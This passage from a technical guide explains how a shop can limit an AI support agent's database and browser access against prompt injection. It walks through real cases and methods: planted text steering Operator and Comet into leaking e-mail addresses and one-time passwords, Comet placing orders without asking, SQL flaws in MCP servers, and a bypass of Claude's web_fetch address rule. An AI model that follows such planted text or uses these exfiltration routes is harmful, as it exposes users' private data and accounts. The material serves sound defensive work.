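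Supabase's server wrapped query results in warnings against following any commands inside them. The company tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to steer, and tried using another model to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

In July, gregnr and tptacek had already argued on the discussion site Hacker News about whether such warnings could work. gregnr, a Supabase engineer, wrote that the published attacks stopped working after the company added the warnings, even against the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, but he described the warnings only as mitigations. He also complained that General Analysis hadn't followed Supabase's procedure for reporting flaws. tptacek compared the approach to cleaning up a stranger's code and then running it, which in tptacek's view has never worked. The test result is some evidence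 that the warnings help, but it covers only known attacks, and an attacker can keep changing the wording.

Supabase's main advice was never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live data of real customers. It recommended using a development database, or a copy of the production data with personal details removed or disguised. It conceded that many people who build apps by prompting an AI have only the live database to work on. For companies that run the whole system themselves, it suggested CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the tool calls.

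That advice works for a developer building a support system, who can test it with invented tickets. The shop can't follow it, because its agent has to look up real orders to answer customers.

### What Supabase's server offers now

At the time of its reply, Supabase offered only MCP software that others could run. On 3 October 2025, 17 days later, Supabase (2025) launched a hosted server and again described it as a tool for development. The server can now list tables, run any SQL command, change the schema, read logs and deploy code. Three settings narrow this access:

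- Read-only mode runs queries under a Postgres account that can't write, and turns off the other tools that change things.
- Project scoping limits the agent to one project.
- Feature groups let the developer remove whole sets of tools, such as those that deploy code.

Supabase recommends the first two by default, and its setup pages can fill them in. But they are options in the server's web address, and an address that omits both gives the agent write access to every project in the organisation.

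A newer protection asks the user to confirm destructive SQL. Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a copy of Supabase's documentation from October 2026, describes it as a guardrail that may not catch every destructive command. It works only in applications that can display the request, and users can switch it off. It probably wouldn't have interrupted the General Analysis attack, because the agent only read one table and added a row to another.

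Supabase has also relaxed its advice. In May 2026 it told users never to connect the server to production data. The October documentation allows it when a task requires production evidence, provided the developer uses read-only mode, one project, few tools and the narrowest query that answers the question. This is more realistic, since many developers ignored the old rule. However, the model writes the query, so malicious input that steers the model can also make the query broader.

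Access tokens have improved more slowly. Until August 2026, a personal access token had all the permissions of its owner's account. Supabase then began to offer tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions, but at first these didn't work with the MCP server. By October, Supabase was instructing users in its documentation to create a limited token for automated runs.

Supabase advises against giving this server to customers because the server runs with the developer's permissions. Supabase has another MCP server for connecting an app's users, which it planned to base on those users' existing permissions and row-level rules. That would be a better starting point for the shop than `service_role`. The main server's `execute_sql` still accepts any query, and Supabase considers prompt injection the biggest concern even in read-only mode.

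### A SQL injection bug in Supabase Studio

Supabase has also had a conventional SQL injection bug in Supabase Studio, the web dashboard where developers view and edit their tables. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P*, an entry in the company's list of flaws found by its models, explains how the bug worked.

When a developer filters a table, Studio reads the filter from the page's web address and builds a query from it. It normally escaped the filter's value, marking it so that the database would treat it as data, but it pasted values written as lists into the query unchanged. An attacker could hide SQL in a link, and Studio would run it as soon as a logged-in developer opened the page. The attacker needed only the project's identifier and the table's number, and the number is fairly easy to guess. The SQL ran through a service-role connection, so it had much the same power as the agent in the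 demonstration.

Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in April 2026 by analysing the code. According to Anthropic's report, nobody had yet reproduced it on a running system. Supabase released a patch on 3 May, and Anthropic published the entry on 17 August. Anyone who runs their own copy of Studio needs a version with the patch.

| | Studio's filter | The ticket demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker's text arrives | A link that a developer opens | A ticket that an agent reads |
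| Who writes the harmful SQL | The attacker | The model |
| What went wrong in the code | Studio pasted a value into a query | Nothing |
| What stops it | Escaping every value | Less access, or no outside text |

This was an implementation bug by the earlier test, because a perfect filter would treat every value as data. The patch doesn't stop the ticket attack, because that attack never involves the filter.

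### Bugs in other database servers

Anthropic's example MCP servers for the SQLite and Postgres databases also had SQL flaws. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* covers the SQLite server, which inserted untrusted text directly into SQL statements. Developers had copied its code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025. When Trend Micro reported the flaw that June, Anthropic replied that the server was out of scope because it was an archived demonstration, and that no patch was planned.

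Trend Micro also gives the example of a support desk, where a customer's ticket uses the flaw to create a second ticket that skips the usual screening. An agent that reads the second ticket then e-mails customer data to the attacker. The flaw makes this attack easier only because the support desk screens its tickets. The shop has no such screening, so its customers can put planted text in an ordinary ticket. Trend Micro's suggested repair blocks multiple commands in one call, but still runs any single query that the model writes.

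The Postgres server was supposed to be read-only. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the server ran the agent's query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which Postgres blocks any change. But it accepted several commands in one call, so the query could end the transaction early and then delete every table.

A researcher reported this flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog found it independently the following spring. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, released a corrected copy of the server in April 2025. Anthropic corrected the source code in May and archived the project the same day, but didn't publish the corrected version as a package. That August, people were still downloading the faulty package about 21,000 times a week.

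The fix makes Postgres accept only one command per call, so the server is read-only as promised. An agent steered by malicious input can still read every table the account can read.

Similar bugs have kept appearing. In September 2026 AWS announced that its own Postgres MCP server, which checked queries against a list of forbidden commands, had missed some that could change data. Vivek reports that the security researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers that year, including MariaDB's official one. (Vivek's company sells a hosted alternative, so it gains from such findings, but the AWS and Datadog cases show the same weakness.)

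These servers relied on their own code to recognise or contain a harmful query. It is safer to connect through a read-only database account, which AWS calls the strongest control. Postgres then rejects any change to the tables, even if the server's checks fail. Supabase's read-only mode works this way.

An agent with a restricted account can still do some harm. Datadog found that the Postgres server reused connections between calls, so one call could set a connection's time limit to a millisecond. Later queries on that connection would fail, even if they came from someone else. The fix closes the connection after each call.

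### Four designs for the shop

After the changes to file search, a malicious ticket could lead the shop's agent to cause harm by nine routes. The table shows how many of those routes remain with each way of giving the agent order data.

| Design | What a steered agent can read | Can it change the database? | Routes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 30 tables | Yes | 9 |
| Read-only account | 30 tables | No | 8 |
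| View of orders | One table, with all 50,000 customers | No | 8 |
| Fixed query | One customer's orders | No | 6 |

A **read-only account** prevents an attacker from wiping the orders table or changing delivery addresses. It also stops a steered agent from saving planted text in a row where a later session would read it. The support job only involves looking up records, so the shop loses little, and employees can still correct records themselves.

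But read-only access protects the shop's data much less than it would have protected the tokens in the Supabase demonstration. There, as Willison notes, the agent had to write to the database to get the tokens out, so read-only mode would have removed the outbound channel. The shop's agent also has `reply_to_ticket`, so it can read 50,000 customers' details with a read-only account and put them in a reply.

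A **view** is a saved query that other queries can use like a table. The shop could create one that leaves out names, addresses and payment details:

```
CREATE VIEW support_orders AS
SELECT order_no, customer_no, status, delivery_date FROM orders
```

The shop would then give the agent's account permission to read this view and none of the 30 tables. The agent could still write its own queries, such as one to find all of a customer's late parcels. It could no longer answer questions about stock or refunds unless the shop added that data to a view too.

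There are still eight routes, but the damage from a theft depends on which columns the view includes. A list of order numbers and delivery dates is worth much less to a thief than a list of names and home addresses. The view still covers every customer, though, so if the shop later adds addresses to let the agent confirm where a parcel is going, an attacker can again get all of them.

Vivek recommends time limits and a limit on the number of rows per call. The row limit wouldn't do much to stop an attacker from copying records, because SQL can combine many records into one row. An attacker who didn't combine them would need 2,500 calls to copy 50,000 records at 20 rows per call, which someone might notice.

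The **fixed query** replaces `run_sql` with the narrow look-up tool suggested earlier, here named `look_up_orders`, which runs a query that a programmer wrote:

```
SELECT order_no, status, delivery_date, address FROM orders WHERE customer_no = ?
```

The tool has no parameters. When the model calls it, the program finds the customer number of whoever sent the ticket and puts it in place of the question mark. The address can stay in this query because a hostile customer who steers the agent gets only their own address.

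### Why the model must not supply the customer number

If the tool took the customer number as a parameter, which would be easier to build, a steered model could enter any number from 1 to 50,000, even if it had been told to use the number of whoever wrote the ticket. Someone who wanted a former partner's address would need only one successful call. The tool would run the same query and be just as safe from SQL injection, but that wouldn't prevent this misuse, because every number in the range is a valid value.

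Asking the model for the ticket number has the same weakness, because a steered model could give another customer's ticket number. The program therefore has to start a new session for each ticket and record the ticket's sender before the model reads anything. The agent should also see only that ticket. Otherwise, data from one customer's ticket or orders would still be in the model's input when it read the next customer's message.

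The model can safely choose some values. If a customer has 30 orders, the tool could accept an order number from the model and look for a row that matches both that number and the customer number supplied by the program. A steered agent that tried someone else's order number would get no result.

Vivek likewise advises that software serving several companies from one database should take the company's identity from the login, never from a parameter that the model fills in. A ticket that arrives by e-mail identifies the customer less reliably than a login, because people can forge a sender's address. If an attacker forged another customer's address, the program would look up that customer's orders, but `reply_to_ticket` would send the answer to the real customer. The attacker would gain nothing unless the agent had another outbound channel, such as `control_browser`. As long as the agent has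 that tool, the shop should take tickets through its customers' accounts where it can.

Row-level security can also restrict the agent to one customer. The program stores the customer number in a variable on the database connection, and a rule on each table hides every row with a different number. Programmers then don't have to repeat the restriction in each query. Programs often share a few database connections among many requests, and Vivek warns that a common mistake is to leave the variable set on the connection, where it can carry over to the next customer's request. PostgreSQL's `SET LOCAL` command avoids this by making the variable expire when the transaction ends.

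Combining these rules with `run_sql`, so that the model can write any query but should see only one customer's rows, would be weaker than the fixed query, because a model that can write any SQL may be able to change the variable itself. The agent's account must also be subject to the rules, and `service_role` was not.

With `look_up_orders`, the agent loses one source of private data and one tool that could change records, which reduces the number of routes from eleven to six. Using a separate session for each ticket keeps the agent from seeing other customers' tickets and removes two more routes. Three of the remaining four use the browser, and the fourth is sending false messages to other customers.

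### What the fixed query can't answer

Datadog argues that agents often need more open-ended tools than fixed queries allow. With `run_sql`, the shop's agent could answer questions that nobody had planned for, such as whether a replacement lid fits a kettle bought three years ago. If it has `look_up_orders` instead, it can answer only from what the query returns, and it can't help someone who asks about a present that another person ordered or a customer who writes from a new address that doesn't match any account.

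The shop can recover much of this by studying what the agent used `run_sql` for. A week of logs covers 2,800 tickets, and a programmer can turn the most common look-ups into fixed queries. One might return a customer's refunds, and another the parts that fit a given product. The parts query doesn't need a customer number, because the shop could publish the same information on its website. Each new query takes some programming and has to go through the same review, so employees will probably still handle the rarest questions.

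An analyst who wants to know which kettles customers return most often needs free-form SQL, and the shop can provide it through a separate agent. That agent should work on a copy of the database that omits names, addresses and free text, and should have no access to tickets.

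## Limiting browser control

Three of the four routes still open in the shop use `control_browser`. A browser is harder to restrict than a database tool because the effect of its basic actions depends on the page. A click can open a message on one page and delete it on another.

### How an agent operates a browser

The program that runs the agent first has to turn a web page into something the model can read. It can send a screenshot, and the model then responds with the coordinates of the spot to click. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, reports that models often miss small targets this way, such as the days in a pop-up calendar. (He runs a company that makes a browser agent.)

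The program can also send the page's structure as text. In one of Vardanyan's examples, the raw code for a single box for entering a weight takes more than 100 lines. Browsers also maintain a shorter outline, called the accessibility tree, for software such as screen readers. There, the same box takes up two entries and has the number 39. To fill it in, the model calls a `type` tool with that number and the text. Similar tools click, scroll and navigate to an address.

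Neither view reliably shows the model who wrote what. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) points out that an advertisement and the site's own checkout button both arrive as text. He cites figures showing that 92 per cent of web pages include third-party content, so even a trustworthy site can bring in outside text.

### Why the agent inherits every login

When someone logs in to a site, the site sends their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests. The cookie identifies the user, so they don't have to enter their password again. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookies, so the site treats its requests as the user's.

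The shop's agent works in a support employee's browser. Suppose that browser is logged in to the courier, the payment company, the wholesaler, the shop's e-mail and its social media page. The agent needs only the courier's site, to look up why a delivery failed. The e-mail login is probably the most dangerous, because other sites send their password-reset links to that account.

Saved payment details are ambient authority too. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to order a watch on an imitation of Walmart's site. Comet sometimes placed the order with the user's stored card and address, without checking with the user first.

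### What the same-origin policy does

Browsers already have a strong rule for keeping sites apart, the same-origin policy. A script on one page can read another page's data only if both pages have the same origin, meaning the same scheme (such as `https`), host name (such as `www.example.com`) and port number. This prevents a hostile site open in one tab from reading data from a bank's site open in another.

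The same-origin policy restricts scripts but lets users move data between sites themselves. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that a user who copies something from one site and pastes it into another doesn't violate the policy. An agent moves data in much the same way, but it may be following instructions in text that a stranger wrote.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, analyse an attack of this kind on Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI:

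1. The user asks the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub.
2. The agent opens the issue, which a stranger wrote, and planted text steers it.
3. The agent opens Hacker News, where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookie, and the site returns the user's private e-mail address.
4. The e-mail address is now in the model's input, and the agent passes it to a site that the attacker controls.

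The data passed from Hacker News to the attacker's site through the model's input, where the same-origin policy doesn't apply. Hacker News received a request with a valid cookie, the attacker's site received text from a visitor, and no script read another site's data.

### How seven browsers handled it

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. They looked at a version of the attack that needs only one page. A web page can display another site inside a frame, and the same-origin policy stops the two from reading each other's content. But if the user asks for a summary, the agent may read both. Planted text on the outer page can then steer the agent to type the summary into a form that sends it to the attacker.

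The whole attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini also let their agents read frames from other sites, so a successful prompt injection could probably do the same there. A bank can block this version of the attack by not allowing its pages to appear in frames, but an agent could still open the bank's site directly, as in the Operator attack.

Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't appear to pass the contents of frames to their agents. Firefox was the most restrictive, sending the model a page's text only when the user clicked a button for a summary. This is much safer but rules out most of what people want an agent for. The browsers followed no common standard. Edge's agent, for example, apparently couldn't see frames but freely read other open tabs.

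OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection is partly fair, since the study was designed to test what the agents could reach, not how easily attackers could steer them. But it means users are protected only if the model resists every attempt to steer it.

### The Comet demonstration and its aftermath

In the best-known early case, in 2025, the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on Comet. According to Vardanyan, the team hid instructions in a web page where the user couldn't see them. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the instructions and took actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's e-mail. Iqbal quotes Brave's conclusion that the same-origin policy becomes "effectively useless" once an agent follows such text.

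Perplexity has since published research on reducing prompt injection. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no third-party testing disclosed by the company. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Comet could read other sites' frames but not their tabs. Perplexity hadn't replied to their report when they published the paper.

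### Attack rates in 2026

Wang and colleagues measured how often such transfers succeed. In each run, the user had the agent do something on a page with private data, such as a bank or pharmacy account, then sent it to a page with a different origin, where an attacker had planted text. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the private data the attacker wanted into the second page. In the commercial browsers, they tested each model three times on every pairing of ten kinds of first page with five kinds of second page, for a total of 150 runs per model.

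| Browser and model | Leaks in 150 runs | Leaks in the 30 runs with a Google Form |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 28 |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 30 |
| ChatGPT Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 99 | 29 |

Comet with GPT-5.4 leaked about as often. Three runs are too few to say much about any one pair of pages, but overall these browsers leaked in roughly two-thirds of runs.

The attack almost always worked on the Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page. On imitations of X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit, it worked in 204 of 360 runs, or 57 per cent. Control of the page may not fully explain the difference, since a form that asks for personal details gives the agent an ordinary reason to enter them.

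In BrowserOS, an open-source browser, GPT-5.4 leaked data to the Reddit pages in an average of 20 per cent of runs when the researchers wrote the planted text by hand. The average rose to 54 per cent when another model repeatedly revised the text based on what had failed. Testing only fixed attacks can therefore make a browser seem much safer than it is.

Most of the pages were imitations generated by GPT-5.4. That probably doesn't explain the high rates, because the same model in BrowserOS leaked in 40 to 98 per cent of runs on saved copies of real pages. The age of the models matters more, because newer ones may do much better. Willison reports a coding agent test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models from mid-2026.

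Data also leaked in tests without an attacker. When one site appeared in a frame on another and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary in a text box on the outer page, the agent put the framed site's data in that box in every run. It never did this when it visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text.

### Two defences built around web pages

In January 2026, Trail of Bits recommended that browser makers extend the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a version of this policy. It labels whatever the agent reads with its origin and applies the same label to any text the model produces from it. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

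In BrowserOS, this reduced the leak rate to zero and increased running time by 2 to 6 per cent. The leak rate falls to zero only if the user refuses the harmful requests. The rule also interrupts legitimate work when the agent's job is to move data between sites. A similar rule for the shop's replies would interrupt the agent each time it copied a delivery status from the courier's site into an answer.

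Iqbal's INTACT, from October 2026, works within a single page. It records which party's script created or changed each element, such as a button or a paragraph. It then shows the model one element at a time, along with a log of earlier steps, so text in an advertisement can't influence the model's decision about a checkout button. Ordinary code allows only actions the element supports, and prompts the user before acting on third-party content.

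Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real web pages. Of these attacks, 73.1 per cent got through the planning stage with a conventional design, compared with 12.8 per cent with INTACT. Those that got through with INTACT could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7 per cent of legitimate tasks. These are good results, but the test doesn't cover attacks that span several pages, such as the one on Operator. INTACT also trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, which presumably includes customer reviews stored there.

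### Sending data out by opening an address

An agent can send data out just by opening a web address, without filling in a form. When a browser opens `https://courier.example/parcel/K20417`, the courier's server receives the whole address, including the parcel number. If a steered agent opens an address on the attacker's site that contains a customer's name, the attacker's server receives the name, even if there is no page at that address.

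"Read-only" is a misleading description of a browsing tool. Browsers normally use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit something. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb points out that Claude's `web_fetch` tool could leak data even though it could send only GET requests.

Claude's input can include private data from earlier conversations. The obvious attack is to plant text that steers Claude into opening a web address containing that data. Anthropic blocked this by limiting `web_fetch` to addresses that came from the user or a search, so the tool refused any address the model had composed. Because ordinary code enforced this rule, planted text could not override it.

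In July 2026, Ayush Paul got around the rule by using links on fetched pages. This worked because an attacker who writes the links can learn something from which ones the agent opens. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had already found this gap internally.

Since the repair, Claude can no longer move from one fetched page to the next unless a search returns the second page or the user supplies its address. That is acceptable for a tool that looks things up. It would cripple a full browser, which is why a browser needs limits on which sites it can contact at all. (OpenAI's Lockdown Mode goes further still, by restricting ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages.)

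### A missing check in Claude for Chrome

`web_fetch` leaked data by doing something it was built to do. A flaw published the same month was instead an ordinary bug in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude operate the user's existing browser.

In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that another extension could send Claude for Chrome any instructions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks. Three are practice exercises, three operate particular sites such as DoorDash, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

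According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Manifold Security then found that the extension started these tasks after a click on Anthropic's site without checking whether a person had clicked. A hostile extension with access to that site could fake the click. Manifold reported this on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, but the version released on 7 July still contained the faulty code, which remained unpatched as of 14 July.

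This is a bug by the earlier test, because a perfect implementation would reject fake clicks. Manifold says one line of code would fix it. The choice of model made no difference. But the missing check would have mattered little if all nine tasks had been practice exercises. The harm comes from the access to mail, documents and a calendar that the extension has by design.

Manifold also rated the flaw as more severe when the agent had more authority. It scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting, where the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and 9.6 for users who had turned on "Act without asking".

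Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues that organisations are wrong to evaluate a browser agent by checking for known bugs, because no patch changes the authority the agent carries. That seems right, although a vendor can narrow this authority, as Anthropic did by reducing it from any instruction to nine tasks. Claude for Chrome also blocks some sensitive sites entirely, including banks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner still caution users against Claude for Chrome in particular, because it can run its own scripts inside web pages.

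### Five ways to limit a browser

| Limit | What it stops | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logged-out browser | Acting as the user on any site | Outside text still comes in, and data can leave in addresses and forms | No pages that need a login |
| A separate profile | Use of any login outside that profile | Anything the remaining logins allow | Someone has to set it up and keep extra logins out |
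| A list of permitted sites | Visits to the attacker's site and to unrelated accounts | Misuse of the permitted sites | Pages break if they load parts from unlisted sites |
| Read-only browsing | Orders, payments and changed settings | Theft of anything the agent can read | No forms, which can include search boxes |
| Rules for a site's actions | Any action the rules forbid | Misuse of the actions they allow | Someone has to map the site and update the rules |

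A logged-out browser is the best choice for general research if nothing else gives the agent private data. A browser profile has its own cookies, history and saved passwords, so a new one starts with no logins. A new profile is easy to create, but it gradually provides less protection if employees use it to log in to other sites for convenience.

A list of permitted sites has to apply to the connections the browser makes. When Meng and colleagues considered blocking only the agent's `navigate` tool, they found an agent could still reach the forbidden site by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. The list also needs to include the other servers a site depends on. Amazon, for example, loads its product images from a different address.

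In Chrome, Google limits the agent to a list of origins related to the task, some of which it can only read. This is a sensible default, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides what is related, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Third-party content can also get past the limit when the browser attributes it to a permitted site. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that browsers attributed 58.7 per cent of third-party elements to the site itself.

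### Rules for a site's actions

ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues built, allows finer control. A rule about clicks would be useless, because the same position on the screen means different things on different pages. But a click that places an order or deletes a project has to send a request to the site's server, and that request has a stable meaning. ceLLMate therefore checks requests, however the agent produced them.

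It relies on what the researchers call an agent sitemap, a list that translates a site's requests into named actions. They expect sites to publish these lists, but an organisation can also write its own. For the courier's site, part of the list might look like this, with a rule for each action:

| Request | Action | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /parcels/{number}` | View a parcel | Allow |
| `POST /parcels/{number}/address` | Redirect a parcel | Deny |
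| `POST /collections` | Book a paid collection | Deny |

Rules can also have conditions. For example, one rule in the paper allows an Amazon order only if the total is at most 50 dollars. An agent could get around this limit by placing two orders of 49 dollars each, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one.

For general-purpose agents, a language model selects the rules from a prepared set. It sees only the user's task and the descriptions of the rules, so text on a web page can't influence its choice. The user confirms the selection, which then stays fixed until the user changes it. On 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, three models from 2025 chose exactly the right rules 94 to 100 per cent of the time. They were less reliable at filling in values such as a spending limit, getting 81 to 97 per cent right on the shopping tasks that needed one.

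To test the blocking, the researchers assumed that the attacker had complete control of the agent. They replaced it with 12 scripts that directly attempted an attacker's goals on the programming site GitLab, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. The rules allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. The protection doesn't depend on the model, so the test didn't need to measure how often planted text steers one. ceLLMate added a modest delay, with a series of page loads taking 13.9 seconds without it and between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds with it.

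All 12 attacks needed an action that the rules forbade, so correct rules nearly guaranteed the perfect score. ceLLMate can't stop an attacker from misusing a permitted action, such as posting private data in a GitLab comment. If a sitemap leaves out a dangerous request, the only protection against it is whatever the model provides. ceLLMate also doesn't yet cover WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. The researchers wrote their GitLab sitemap, which covers 51 functions, by hand. Doing that for hundreds of sites would be a lot of work, though it's quite reasonable for an agent that visits a single site every day.

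### From five sites to one in the shop

The shop's agent needs a logged-in browser, because the courier shows the reason for a failed delivery only to the shop's account. The shop can give the agent its own browser profile, logged in only to the courier's site, and block connections to all servers except those the courier's pages need. The profile should contain no saved cards or passwords. The setup takes an afternoon, and the agent can still do its job.

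An attacker who steers the agent can then no longer use it to refund himself through the payment company, order stock from the wholesaler, read the shop's e-mail, post on its social media page or open an address on his own site.

There are still four routes, because the agent can still read private data on the courier's site and change things there. The shop's courier account lists its recent parcels with each recipient's name and address. A steered agent could look up a stranger's parcel and put the address in its reply to the attacker, which the fixed database query was meant to prevent. It could also copy the address into the delivery note on the attacker's own parcel, if the courier shows him that note. Worst for the shop, it could redirect other customers' parcels to an address the attacker chooses.

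If the courier offers a view-only login, the shop should use it. That would stop the redirections and delivery notes, leaving two routes. Otherwise, rules like those in the table above would do the same. To stop the agent from reading other customers' addresses, the shop needs a stricter rule that lets it open only the parcel for the current ticket. The program has to supply that parcel number, as it does the customer number in `look_up_orders`.

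## Enforcing limits outside the model

The shop wants the agent to open only the current ticket's parcel on the courier's site, and it could impose this limit in three ways. It could state the limit in the model's instructions. It could have a second model scan each ticket for attempts to get around the limit. Or the program could look up whose parcel the agent has requested and refuse the request if the parcel isn't the ticket sender's.

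The first two depend on how a model reads the ticket, which the attacker writes. David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, because attackers have endless ways to reword them. The third only compares two customer numbers, both from the shop's own records. A hostile customer can steer the agent into requesting any parcel, but his wording can't change the result of the comparison.

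This matters most against an attacker who keeps trying. If a filter catches 99 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 tickets has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one through. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99 per cent a failing grade in application security, since attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. Repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chances against the comparison. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so a log of failed tool calls may also reveal one before it works.

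Ordinary code doesn't always have this advantage. The AWS database server used ordinary code to check queries against a list of forbidden commands, but it judged queries by their wording and missed some. The comparison could also contain a bug, but a programmer can fix that, whereas nobody can yet fix a model's tendency to follow planted text.

### Dropping to the sender's privileges

The shop can decide which limits to enforce by using a rule from Willison's exchange with Baibhav Bista, which David C recommends, that an agent reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. For customer support, a practical version is to give the agent access only to what an employee would tell the customer over the phone after confirming who they are.

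| Tool | What the sender may have | What the program enforces |
|---|---|---|
| `read_tickets` | Their own ticket | Each session contains one ticket |
| `search_files` | Manuals and published rules | The machine holds only the 200 copied files |
| `look_up_orders` | Their own orders | The program supplies the customer number |
| `control_browser` | The status of their own parcel | Only requests to view that parcel go through |
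| `reply_to_ticket` | An answer | The program supplies the ticket number |

The last row is new. Until now, the model chose which ticket to answer, so a steered agent could send false messages to other customers. If the program fills in the ticket number, the reply can go only to the person who wrote the ticket. If the code is correct, this change and the browser rules together close the last four of the original eleven routes.

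*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) reaches much the same answer for a furniture retailer's chatbot. It suggests that the system should prevent the model from accessing anyone else's data during a customer's session. This leaves open what the paper calls a "screenshot attack", in which a customer gets the bot to write something embarrassing and publishes it. The shop's agent could similarly promise a hostile customer a refund he isn't owed, because comparing customer numbers doesn't check whether what the agent writes is true.

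A session can also contain text from more than one person. For example, the courier's page might show a driver's note. On a cautious reading of the rule, the agent should then keep only the privileges that the driver and the customer share. The driver can't receive the agent's reply to the customer, but text planted in his note could make the agent include a link containing the customer's address. If the customer clicked the link, the address would go to the driver's site. The program should therefore remove links and images from replies unless they point to the shop's own pages.

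The rule works well here because the shop's agent serves one stranger at a time. It is much harder to apply to a personal assistant. If a user asks the assistant to read a stranger's e-mail and then add a meeting to the user's calendar, dropping to the stranger's privileges would prevent it from opening the calendar. Such an agent needs a way to use outside text without letting that text determine its actions.

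### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building an agent like this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

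The strictest is the **action-selector**. The model translates a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the results. In the shop, it might send the order status, send the returns policy or pass the ticket to an employee. Planted text in a file or a database can't affect the model because it never reads that text, and a hostile ticket can at worst make it select the wrong action. But someone has to think of every action in advance, and the agent loses most of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

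With **plan-then-execute**, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any tool results. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an e-mail to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, but it can change what the e-mail says. How much this protects depends on the tools in the plan. An agent whose plan only allows finding and moving files could still find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

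The **map-reduce** pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and may return only a very simple answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If the task is to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, text in a malicious file can get that file marked as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

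Map-reduce is a special case of the **dual LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an e-mail address, for example, the program stores it under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can then call a tool to send a message to `$VAR` without receiving the address itself, and ordinary code fills in the address just before the message is sent.

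In **code-then-execute**, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, which can call tools and quarantined models. The agent can't take any action the program doesn't contain. As with a fixed plan, outside text can still alter the data that passes through the program.

The last pattern, **context minimisation**, deals with instructions planted in the request itself. The model turns the customer's message into a database query. The program then deletes the message before the model writes an answer from the results, so planted text can't shape the answer. The shop's replies would also miss useful details, such as the customer needing the kettle by Friday.

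The patterns are easier to apply to narrow jobs. The shop's sales analyst has a separate agent that needs free-form SQL. Its model could write a query and code to display the results without reading them, so text planted in the database couldn't steer it. But the model also couldn't check whether the query had answered the question, and the analyst would have to ask again if it hadn't.

### How CaMeL works

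CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of code-then-execute. It was partly a response to a flaw in the dual LLM pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says his address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never sees the address, then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

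CaMeL therefore tracks the data too. Its planning model writes the steps as code in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. (CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", a different meaning from both Hardy's and the one in "dangerous capability".) Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

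To see what the labels add, suppose the shop used CaMeL and had a broader tool than `look_up_orders`, called `find_order`, that returns any customer's order. The plan for one ticket might look like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket()
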